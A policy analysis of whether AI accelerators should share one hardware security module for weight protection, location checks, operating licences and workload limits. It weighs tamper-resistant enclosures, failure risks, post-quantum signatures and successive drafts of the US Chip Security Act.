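Every function uses outside servers, but they can't all use the same one. A landmark has to be near the chip, the developer should control the key server, and a licence issuer can work entirely by post. The functions can share the procedure for checking a chip's signed evidence. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists three ways to do this: through a remote service, on the customer's own machine, or through Trust Outpost, a product that doesn't depend on a network connection. A developer and an export official could therefore examine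 the same kind of evidence without relying on each other's servers.

Current accelerators already have a device key and signed firmware, so adding a function that uses them is cheap. Sharing them saves little, though, because buyers have already paid for them. The expensive parts are data-path access and the enclosure. Workload limits are the main reason to add data-path access, while an enclosure strengthens all four functions, so sharing the enclosure could save the most.

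### Where to put the module

Petrie and Aarne list seven technical options in the second flexHEG report. The five below differ in how well they resist attack, how long they would take to deploy and which functions they can support.

| Placement | Security | Time to deployment | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing confidential computing | Good against remote attackers, weak against someone who opens the machine | Available now | Weight protection, identity for location checks, records of workloads but no limits on them |
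| The GPU's own security processor | Hard to tamper with but hard for outsiders to audit | About a year for a simple licence, two to four years for broader rules | All four in principle |
| Network interface controller | A clear boundary around each server, but an attacker may separate the card from the accelerator | Two to four years | Limits on work spread over several servers, encryption of weights between servers |
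| Added chiplet | Strongest | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | All four |
| Peripheral device | Weakest, because its readings are easier to fake | Probably the fastest new hardware | Evidence about workloads |

Confidential computing is the obvious starting point, but Petrie and Aarne point out that makers of fast CPUs have to balance security against other priorities, and that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in the protected environments without physical access to the hardware.

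On existing chips, the GPU's security processor comes closest to a single module. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. An attacker would struggle to alter signals that never leave the chip. However, Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot called voltage glitching. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check. A foreign government would also have to trust a closed design, and only the manufacturer could sign new firmware.

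A network card is easier to replace, and some data-centre operators already make their own. They also have their own systems for encrypting traffic and setting up clusters, which would be costly to change. Like any separate module, the card has to be paired with its accelerator so that a smuggler can't take the accelerator and leave the card behind.

A chiplet is a small separate piece of silicon inside the same package as the accelerator. Aghanoury, Sehatbakhsh and Ghosh (2025) distinguish designs that put security in the main core or a coprocessor from designs that put it in an active interposer, the layer of silicon that connects chiplets. Either a chiplet or a dedicated block on the main chip would give outsiders a separate design to inspect. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of integration offers the best security and access to data, but it needs the chip designer's help and can't protect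 chips already in use.

Peripheral devices avoid most of the delay. A server's control module, a plug-in card that manages the machine, already receives information such as power use, and operators can replace it without replacing the motherboard. But it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could feed it false readings. It could help an inspector but would be a poor place to enforce a limit. The remaining options are processors inside the accelerator's memory, which Samsung and others are trying to develop, and measuring circuits on the chip, with an outside server doing the checking.

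A processor could take on several functions soon, but rivals would struggle to trust it. The alternative is to wait for a chiplet that they could inspect.

### What an enclosure does

Manufacturers have used secure enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic coprocessors, small devices that hold keys and encrypt data. In one common design, a thin conductor runs back and forth through the walls, and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through a wall. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the machine, and a loss of battery power counts as tampering.

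An enclosure can also work without a battery. The device measures small electrical irregularities in the wall and derives its secret key from them, so anyone who damages the wall destroys the key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. But Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond within milliseconds. An attacker might also read the key from the circuits while the device is using it.

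Accelerators are harder to enclose than coprocessors because they produce far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that 700 watts passing through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick would leave the chip about 42°C hotter than the outside. That is tolerable, but hotter chips would have less margin. Air-cooled machines need openings, which designers could fill with metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. In a liquid-cooled machine, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

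Repairs are another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. That is about two interruptions for every 72 chips, the number in one of Nvidia's large racks. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If nobody may open the enclosure, its maker could include spare accelerators, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. Spares work better in a rack where every chip connects through central switches than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but an attacker who defeats it gets all the chips at once.

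No one has shown that an enclosure can keep out a state. In April 2025, only four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because a thief may need to open only one machine to steal a model's weights, whereas a state evading a limit on large training runs would have to open thousands.

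### Proving the past and binding the future

Suppose a company declares that it trained no model above an agreed limit in 2026, and inspectors examine the enclosures in January 2027. If the seals are intact, they can rely on the chips' signed records. If some are broken, they reject the records and the company has to explain itself. Tamper evidence is enough here, provided the company fears being caught. Petrie and Aarne call such a company a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to escape detection. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in altering cars to pass emissions tests.

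Suppose a state promises not to exceed the limit in 2027, then openly abandons the promise in March. It opens the enclosures, bypasses the guarantee processors and starts training. The other states can tell from the broken seals what has happened, but the enclosure can prevent the run only if it disables the accelerator before training starts.

Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to permanently disable a chip. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through it, which would also work on existing designs. Thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches, called antifuses, could permanently block circuits throughout the chip, but the designer would have to include them from the start. A more experimental option is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy it.

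To protect weights, the enclosure has to erase the keys and any readable data as soon as it detects tampering, because evidence of tampering comes too late once a thief has the file. It doesn't have to destroy the accelerator. Erasing the device key would also stop a smuggler from copying it to fake a location reply. The functions can therefore share the walls, sensors and battery, but a company that wants to protect its weights has no reason of its own to pay for a mechanism that destroys an expensive chip.

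Tamper evidence is also easier to provide. It probably needs no battery or disabling mechanism, and data centres could adapt the seals and cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Attackers have reportedly defeated some older seals, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

### Testing the efficiency argument

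The argument for sharing one module is that auditors would have one design to examine, manufacturers would have one supply chain to secure, no function would need its own area on the chip, and companies that want to protect their weights would pay for much of the hardware.

Sharing the small common core does save on audits. Open-source designs for a root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist, and auditors could compare published plans with scans of randomly chosen chips. But the code that tracks a training run is much more complicated than the code that signs a random number, so combining them gives an auditor who cares only about location more to check. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers and having them vote on each result. That could reassure rival states, but auditors would have to check three designs instead of one.

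A common supply chain helps most when the module is part of the accelerator's own silicon. Factories then produce both together, so smugglers can't divert accelerators before the module is installed, as they could if it were separate. International use complicates sharing a supply chain, since Petrie and Aarne think it may be important for different parties to make the enclosure and the guarantee processor. States that take part in the design could also introduce subtle weaknesses to exploit later. AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design accelerators too, so each manufacturer would have its own supply chain unless they adopt a common module.

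Sharing saves little chip area on location replies and licences, because they need almost none. Weight protection and cluster limits can share encryption circuits, which saves more. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of its computing power, energy or board space. If the enclosure protects the memory as well as the accelerator, the designer may be able to avoid that overhead.

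The last premise has the best evidence, but only for some of the parts. Customers wanted confidential computing, and Nvidia extended it from single chips to encrypted racks without any law requiring it. That gave governance projects attestation and encrypted links at no extra cost. But the Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* notes that few projects have used such features to build governance tools. The institute's own demonstration with Mithril Security protected a valuable model leased to an untrusted customer, which a company might also pay for.

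Commercial investment in physical protection is less certain. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority in their research plan because they expect companies to develop it to protect weights. Nvidia still excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its confidential computing protects against, so this hasn't happened yet in the most widely used product. In the first flexHEG report, Petrie and colleagues propose that governments create demand through export rules, purchasing requirements and data-centre security standards, though they acknowledge that no suitable standard exists for protecting AI chips from tampering. Companies will probably keep paying for keys, attestation and encryption for commercial reasons, and perhaps for enclosures that erase secrets, but someone else will have to pay for data-path monitoring and for disabling the chip.

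### What it would cost and when it could arrive

Nobody has measured the cost of a complete module. Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is high-level support. These figures come from a footnote and are a "rough guess" at what counts as a significant burden, so they are targets for designers rather than estimates of the hardware's cost. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected the secure processor to be cheap compared with the accelerator and had no major reason to expect an expensive enclosure, but they didn't price either. They planned a prototype that would cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, but didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements.

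Research would cost less than deployment. Petrie and Aarne outline a project of $10 million to $100 million, with these estimates of the work:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapting tamper-evident enclosures | 2–10 |
| Studying existing network cards and designing a guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Recording and checking what accelerators compute | about 24 |
| Checking those records against rules | 14 or more |

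The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years or more, not including the work of fitting the parts into real data centres. The upper end of the research budget, $100 million, is 1% of the cost of a single $10 billion data centre. Most of the work in the table is for workload limits, so the other three functions could go ahead with a much smaller programme.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, measured from when a manufacturer starts serious work to when chips without the module no longer matter at the frontier. They add a rough guess of the time needed to redesign the leading chips to Epoch AI's figure for how long older chips stay useful at the frontier. The first protected chips would arrive much earlier. If growth in computing power slows, older chips will stay useful for longer.

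The 2027 target was meant to get the hardware into the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Developers might still be using those buildings and chips well after 2030. As of December 2026, no chipmaker appears to have announced an accelerator with a guarantee processor. If one began work now, integrated hardware would displace older chips between about August 2030 and late 2034, so the full design will almost certainly miss the 2027 target. A tamper-evident enclosure could barely meet the target if a project started at once and took one year, the shortest time in Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to three years.

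### Location checks don't need to wait

The delay is a strong reason not to tie location verification to a common module, since IAPS expects software to add it cheaply to existing chips. Waiting for integrated hardware would leave officials without location verification while companies install several more generations of accelerators. New hardware would also not help locate chips that smugglers have already moved.

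A better module would still help, because a common enclosure could give the device key stronger protection, which Petrie and colleagues say would make location checks much more trustworthy. This would matter mainly if smugglers learned to extract keys cheaply from many chips. Until then, most of the benefit comes from having landmarks, a register of chips and inspectors who follow up failed checks. These would all remain useful after better chips arrived, so little of the investment in an early system would be wasted. The main danger is that officials might trust such a system too much and inspect fewer sites.

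IFP argues that without trustworthy verification in hardware, governments must either risk misuse or oversee AI so intrusively that they sacrifice privacy. That is a good reason to develop a guarantee processor, which could check a workload without revealing it. But it doesn't justify delaying a location check, because the check reveals only roughly how far a chip is from a server.

The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that countries can verify computing workloads in the near term without a chip that both sides trust. If that is right, the common module is less urgent for verification too, though outside checks still couldn't stop a state that had openly decided to break its promise.

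## How sharing changes the ways the module can fail

A data-centre owner usually wants weight protection to work, so they pay for it and install its security updates. Someone with a smuggled chip wants to defeat the location check, and has physical access to the chip and no deadline. If both functions depend on the same module, everything the smuggler learns about the module also threatens the weights.

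| Function | Who wants it to fail | What they have | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight protection | Criminals, rival companies and states, sometimes the data centre's operator | Often only a network connection, though an operator has the machine | One copy of the weights |
| Location verification | Smugglers and their customers | The chips | A convincing reply for every smuggled chip |
| Operating licence | Smugglers, and owners whose renewal an authority has refused | The chips | A way to keep each chip running |
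| Workload limit | Developers or states that want to exceed an agreed limit | Thousands of chips and the engineers who run them | One large training run that nobody records |

Smugglers can ruin several chips while learning how to defeat the module, then use the method on other chips and sell it. Most weight thieves lack these advantages because a thief who wants a particular model usually has to reach a particular machine while it is running.

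Smugglers might learn to copy device keys so that a computer in Malaysia can answer location checks for chips in Shenzhen. If the same keys sign attestations, a thief could use the method to pass off another computer as a genuine accelerator. A key server that accepts any genuine accelerator might then release the key that decrypts the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only known machines, because the thief would then need the key of a chip in one of them. The smugglers would have much less reason to attack the module if it did not also check location.

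Sharing may also discourage some attacks. A developer that secretly breaks a workload limit on its own chips still needs the module to protect its weights, and any engineer who learns to defeat the module could use the same knowledge to steal them. Smugglers have no weights to lose, so this risk deters only owners who rely on the module to protect their own.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose each of the four functions has its own module, and each module has a 10% chance of being broken within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, and the chance that all four fail is 0.1^4, or 0.01%. If the functions instead share one module with the same 10% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all four fail are both 10%, because the functions can only fail together.

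On average, 0.4 functions fail whether or not they share a module. Sharing makes failures rarer, but each one disables more functions. That is worse if the functions back each other up. For example, if a chip evades its location check, officials can still refuse its next licence as long as licensing works. But if states would abandon a treaty after any breach, they should prefer the shared module. A developer that cares only about its weights faces a 10% risk either way.

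Nobody has measured the real probabilities, so it is more useful to see how the result changes with the assumptions:

| Arrangement | At least one function fails | All four fail | Average number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent modules, 10% risk each | 34% | 0.01% | 0.4 |
| One shared module, 10% risk | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |
| One shared module with better funding, 5% risk | 5% | 5% | 0.2 |
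| One shared module with more code, 20% risk | 20% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Four modules on one chip, 10% risk each, half of it from common causes | 23% | 5% | 0.4 |

Better funding could reduce the risk, since a manufacturer could spend on one module what it would otherwise spread over four. More code could increase it, because every added function gives attackers more places to look for mistakes, and those attackers would now include smugglers. If the risk rises to 20%, the developer's weights are twice as likely to be stolen as with a dedicated module, and the developer may not want the added functions.

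In the last row, each module still has a 10% risk of failure, but half of that risk comes from events that break all four at once. This is more realistic for modules on the same chip, which share a power supply, a factory and probably the manufacturer's signing key. The chance of total failure is then 5%, about 500 times the figure for independent modules in the first row. Separate modules on one chip therefore provide much less protection than they would if their failures were independent.

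### One chip's key, or a flaw in every chip

An attacker who extracts a key can impersonate only one chip, and has to repeat the work for each additional chip. A flaw in the firmware or the design affects every chip of that model, and people who learn of it may be able to exploit it with software alone. Petrie and Aarne say flexHEG should be secure against attacks that leave the hardware intact, because these spread easily, but only resistant to attacks that involve opening the device.

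Losing a single chip's key harms weight protection more than the module's other uses, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Even when a model is split across many chips, a thief who takes over one chip may learn more than that chip's share of the model. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for encrypted clusters, each chip uses a single session key for everything it sends, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. Every recipient needs that key, so a thief who controls one recipient can read what the sender transmits to all the others and forge messages from the sender. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but wouldn't stop the thief from reading the traffic.

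One stolen key does little harm to location checks and licences. Officials can tolerate a few missing chips, and a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 keys. A flaw shared by every chip of one model is much worse for these functions, because all the smuggled ones could escape control at once.

Repairing a flaw also works less well for export controls than for weight protection. When the manufacturer fixes a fault in weight protection, developers can refuse to send keys to chips with the old firmware, which gives operators a reason to update. Smugglers have no such reason. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG device could block its accelerator unless the owner installs firmware updates regularly, perhaps every three months. This would work against a smuggler who hasn't yet exploited the flaw, but one who already controls the firmware could remove the requirement. If the flaw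 is in the read-only program that starts secure boot, no update can repair it, and owners would have to replace the chips.

Workload limits are vulnerable to both kinds of break. When chips count operations, each one relies on the logs it receives from others. One compromised guarantee processor could pass on a model with a log that leaves out most of the computation used to train it, and the uncompromised chips would have no direct way to detect the omission. An auditor might still find that the logged total didn't match the number of chips, their hours of use or the electricity bill.

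A single leak can defeat a defence that seems to protect each chip separately. For example, an accelerator might need a key derived from its enclosure's walls to decrypt its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could unlock all the captured devices, and that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

### Functions that get in each other's way

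A tamper response protects the weights, but a false alarm can be expensive for an operator in the middle of a training run. If each enclosure has a false alarm once in 100 years on average, a cluster of 10,000 separately enclosed accelerators would have about 100 a year, or two a week. If the response only erases keys, each alarm interrupts the work and puts a chip out of use until somebody gives it a new identity. If it destroys the chip, the operator loses 1% of its accelerators every year. Enclosing whole racks of 72 would reduce the number of alarms to one or two a year, but each would affect 72 chips, so the operator would lose just as many over time.

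Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one of them. But ten sensors would produce ten times as many false alarms as one. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then have to disable only nine of the ten sensors instead of all of them.

A saboteur might set off the tamper alarm deliberately. Some sensors react to rapid changes in temperature, so a cooling failure could trigger many enclosures at once. If the response only erases keys, the operator can eventually use the chips again. If the module also destroys chips to enforce limits, every user risks losing chips to sabotage or a false alarm.

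If chips can be disabled remotely, an attacker who stole the key that signs stop orders could shut down thousands of them, and the key's lawful holder could misuse it. Expiring licences need no stop order, so an attacker would have to block renewals and wait for the licences to run out, which gives the operators time to respond.

Location checks also conflict with weight protection. A chip needs a fast connection to an outside landmark to show where it is, but a developer guarding against theft wants as few outside connections as possible. Petrie and Aarne would add another regular message, an "all OK" signal from each accelerator, so that someone can investigate any that stop sending it. The data centre could route both kinds of message through a relay that allows only short messages in a fixed format. This would leave little capacity for smuggling out weights, though it might slow the location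 check.

### Objections from Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and remotely shut down, according to Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded with a blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denied that Nvidia's chips had such features and opposed proposals in the United States to add them.

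Reber called built-in kill switches and backdoors "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut down a system, and that a kill switch creates such a weakness. He pointed out that Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He accepted optional software that users control, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but compared a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

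The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy organisation, makes a similar argument against the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for advanced chips. American government agencies, armed forces and infrastructure operators use the same chips. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might be able to locate those chips or disable them, and people could die if there were no proper backup systems. The Center adds that older chips could still have the flaw after it is fixed in newer ones.

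Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. The next year, a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the part that provided this access. Only one commercial phone used the chip.

The CAIS Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, answers these objections for the bill's supporters. It quotes a clause stating that the bill doesn't require kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It says that timed replies need only a software update, which would use the attestation features already on the chip. The software couldn't read the chip's workload or change its performance. Clipper, by contrast, needed new hardware and gave the government access to the content of messages.

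The supporters are right about timed replies on their own. A chip that supports attestation already signs numbers that outsiders send it, so signing one more for a landmark gives an attacker very little. Nvidia has also moved in this direction. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Foreign neoclouds will have to use that software, so for them it won't be optional, unlike the kind Reber defended. Nvidia says the software cannot disable a chip.

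Reber's argument is much stronger against operating licences and enforced workload limits, because both put a way to stop the chip in hardware that the owner can't change. Reuters reported that a bill Representative Foster planned in 2025 would have directed regulators to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. If a later rule put such a function on the same processor as the location check, the module could shut down the chip even if the check itself remained harmless.

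The supporters would rely on existing attestation, which avoids new hardware, but an attacker who breaks attestation can also fake locations. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill would make the commerce secretary ensure that required mechanisms don't introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. The paper doesn't say how officials would verify locations if the chips' protected environments were compromised.

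The privacy objection also has some merit. Tech Policy Press published a warning that tracking could expose sensitive sites. The CAIS Action Fund responds that a timed reply locates a chip only to within about 50 miles, and that the data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But a useful system also needs a register of where every chip is supposed to be, which would probably be far more precise than a timed reply. A thief looking for military data centres would do better to steal the register than to attack the chips, so the register needs strong protection wherever the replies are processed.

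### Separating the functions inside the module

Manufacturers can put several functions on one module without giving each function access to every secret. The simplest step is to give each function its own key. Then, if a bug reveals the location key, an attacker can fake locations but not attestations.

Separate keys also stop an attacker from getting a false attestation signed. A landmark's random number looks much like the fingerprint of a message, so if the module used one key and signed any number it received, an attacker could send it the fingerprint of a false attestation and get back a valid signature. Labelling each signature with its purpose would prevent this too.

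Neither measure helps much against an attacker who can read the module's secure memory, which probably holds all the keys. If the module derives every key from one master secret, the attacker needs only that secret. Researchers with physical access have already broken protected-execution hardware, so a developer shouldn't assume that one key will stay secret in an attack that exposes the others.

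Isolated processors offer more protection against faulty software. One could hold the keys for weight protection while another checked licences but couldn't read the first's memory. Nvidia's GPUs already have several small cores that might be used in this way. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on those cores appears to be formally verified, meaning that someone has proved mathematically that it meets its specification. Such a proof covers only the properties in the specification, so it doesn't normally protect against a disturbed power supply or a stolen signing key.

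Using several processors to check one another introduces another trade-off. Petrie and Aarne propose using guarantee processors from three manufacturers and requiring two of the processors to agree before the device acts, so one faulty processor can't approve forbidden work by itself. But they acknowledge that adding suppliers may make it more likely that one compromised processor sabotages the chip. That processor might stop responding or damage something it shares with the others.

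Keeping the most trusted code small is probably the most useful measure. Signing a landmark's number takes very little code, and a basic licence check takes only somewhat more. Tracking a training run is much more complicated, so the tracking program shouldn't have direct access to the keys. Instead, a small signing program could provide it with signatures that are valid only for statements about workloads. An attacker who took over the tracking program could then lie about training, but couldn't fake a location or obtain the weights' key.

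FlexHEG's tamper response provides a stronger separation. Nobody could trigger it remotely, so a hacker who controlled the guarantee processor couldn't use the enclosure to destroy the accelerators. But the guarantee processor enforces limits by blocking the accelerator's data, and a hacker could use this ability to stop an entire cluster. The operator could recover by installing clean firmware, so the damage would be much less serious than thousands of destroyed chips, though an attack during an emergency could still do great harm.

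With all these measures, a shared module would fail roughly as described in the last row of the earlier table. Most software faults would affect one function, but a physical attack or a stolen manufacturer's key could still defeat all four. Containing software faults is enough to justify separation, but separation reduces the savings from sharing because each isolated part needs its own design and testing. The location check and weight protection can share a module at fairly low risk. A function that can stop the chip should at least have its own processor and keys, and spare room is not a sufficient reason to add it to the weight-protection module.

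### Signatures that can be replaced

Separate keys and processors don't help if the signature scheme fails. Each scheme relies on a mathematical problem that should take far too long to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, they may be able to forge signatures from the public keys alone, without opening any chips. They could then fake firmware approvals, attestations, location replies and licences. Four separate modules that used the same scheme would all fail too.

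On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so we have no basis for concluding that any AI chip is affected. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards use different mathematics, meant to withstand quantum computers.

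Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They can replace most of the affected software. An AI chip is harder to change because the program that checks the first firmware signature is in read-only memory. If that program supports only one signature scheme, a firmware update can't change how the chip checks that signature.

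The NSA warned of this problem in a press release on 2 December, which Design & Reuse reprinted as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. It said that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that buyers who neglect them may later have to replace the hardware. It also asked for enough spare memory and processing power to run future algorithms. Stern (2026) had given similar advice in conference slides in March, saying that all new hardware should at least be upgradable to full quantum resistance, which probably requires a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust. Petrie and Aarne also want quantum-secure signatures in the guarantee processor, and cite work by the company zeroRISC on using them for secure boot.

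Choosing one post-quantum scheme and fixing it permanently in the chip would still be risky. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that Anthropic published research on two of the new standards, ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA. The research doesn't provide a practical way to break either one, but it left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. Otto also reports that the NSA's advice stressed being able to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength.

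A chip could require two valid signatures at startup, made with schemes based on unrelated mathematics. An attacker would then have to break both schemes. This would need more read-only memory and slow startup slightly, which seems acceptable for a chip that may be in use for five years or more.

Petrie's scattered security blocks would be particularly hard to adapt because the licence check and its public key are built into thousands of places on the chip, which is partly why the blocks resist physical attack. If the signature scheme were broken, attackers could forge licences, and no firmware update could change the blocks. Petrie's 2024 design is weaker against physical attack, but its licence check is in firmware, so the manufacturer could replace both the check and its public key.

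The old signature scheme also has to be replaced before attackers can forge its signatures. A chip uses the old scheme to check the firmware update that replaces it, so attackers who can forge signatures can install their own firmware as easily as the manufacturer can install a repair. Honest owners can avoid this by updating early and then refusing the old scheme. Smugglers have no reason to do so, so the chips they already hold may keep the old scheme for the rest of their working lives.

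## What the United States bills would require

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require checks on where exported AI chips end up. Republican Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, S. 1705, and Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May 2025. The House bill started with four Republicans and four Democrats, counting Huizenga, his co-lead Foster and six original cosponsors, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. By the end of February 2026, six Republicans and four Democrats had cosponsored Cotton's bill, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

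The bill hadn't become law by early December 2026, though congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The first House version would have required the Commerce Department to study nearly everything a shared module might do apart from protecting weights. The latest House version is much narrower, and a company could comply with it without using a security module.

### The bill as introduced

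The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), has two stages. In the first, the commerce secretary has 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before a company exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The bill defines covered chips by their export-control categories, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists as 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products that contain them.

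Within the same 180 days, the secretary must also require companies with export licences to report diversion. (An export licence is permission to ship a chip, unlike an operating licence, which the chip itself would check.) A company must report promptly if it gets "credible information" that a chip is somewhere other than the place named in its application, that another user has it, or that someone has tried to tamper with it. This duty is limited because a seller that never checks its chips may never get such information. The secretary may, but doesn't have to, keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which is close to the register CSET recommends.

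The second stage starts with an assessment, due within a year of enactment. The secretary must examine:

- ways to prevent people from tampering with chips or disabling them
- workload verification
- ways to change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illicitly
- any other suitable method of preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation

If the secretary judges any of these mechanisms appropriate, covered chips must have them within two years of the assessment.

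This second stage could have extended the law well beyond location. Tamper prevention could mean a secure enclosure. Workload verification would supply the evidence needed for a workload limit. Changing how a smuggled chip works could mean slowing or stopping it, probably through an expiring operating licence. Commerce could therefore have required three of the four functions about three years after enactment. The bill doesn't specify shared hardware, but a manufacturer told to add all three at once would have had good reason to put them on one module.

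The assessment would have had to cover each method's effect on chip performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and the cost of defeating the method on a large scale. It would have been useful even if it led to no new rule, because nobody has published a good estimate of that cost.

### How later versions narrowed it

Most of the narrowing happened in the summer of 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft of 15 July, shows the changes, and the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a cleaner draft of 29 August, confirms them. Huizenga meant the August draft for last year's defence bill. For this year's bill he offered a further version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June.

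| Provision | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must check | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Commerce may require them |
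| Second-stage assessment due | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Tamper prevention in the assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workload verification in the assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Changing illicitly acquired chips in the assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Further mechanisms, if Commerce favours them | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

A "destination of concern" is any country under a US arms embargo, including China, plus any other country the secretary adds. The new wording makes the technical task easier, because it comes close to what IAPS called the anti-smuggling problem, but it misses some diversion. If a reseller in Malaysia passes chips to an unapproved company there, the 2025 texts would require an exporter with credible information to report it, but the reporting rule described in the June amendment covers only chips that may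 have gone to a destination of concern.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that falls between the August draft and the June amendment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Like the June amendment, this version covered diversion instead of location and left further mechanisms to the secretary's discretion. But it still required companies to report, and its reporting rule was stronger than the 2025 one. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had *not* been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. They would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding to pings, even without evidence of smuggling. This would fix the main weakness of the original duty, but the June amendment unfortunately makes reporting optional.

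The June amendment also covers fewer products. It applies only to chips and computers designed or marketed for data centres, and it excludes CPUs and network switches. It therefore does not cover gaming chips, even in large clusters built for AI training. It exempts chips inside the United States as well, so a smuggler's domestic supplier would face no checks until the chips left the country.

### Whether the bill requires hardware

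No version requires anyone to add hardware for location checks. The original came closest, because it required chips to be "outfitted with" a mechanism that verifies location, but it allowed that mechanism to be software or firmware and required only techniques that were feasible on the day of enactment. No manufacturer could have redesigned an accelerator in the 180 days it allowed.

The July 2025 draft replaced "outfitted with" by "secured by", a small change that allowed the check to happen away from the chip. It also added a list of acceptable mechanisms, which the June amendment keeps with minor changes:

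- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US company, its subsidiary or another entity the secretary considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- pings from a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware on the chip's side
- any other mechanism or combination that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

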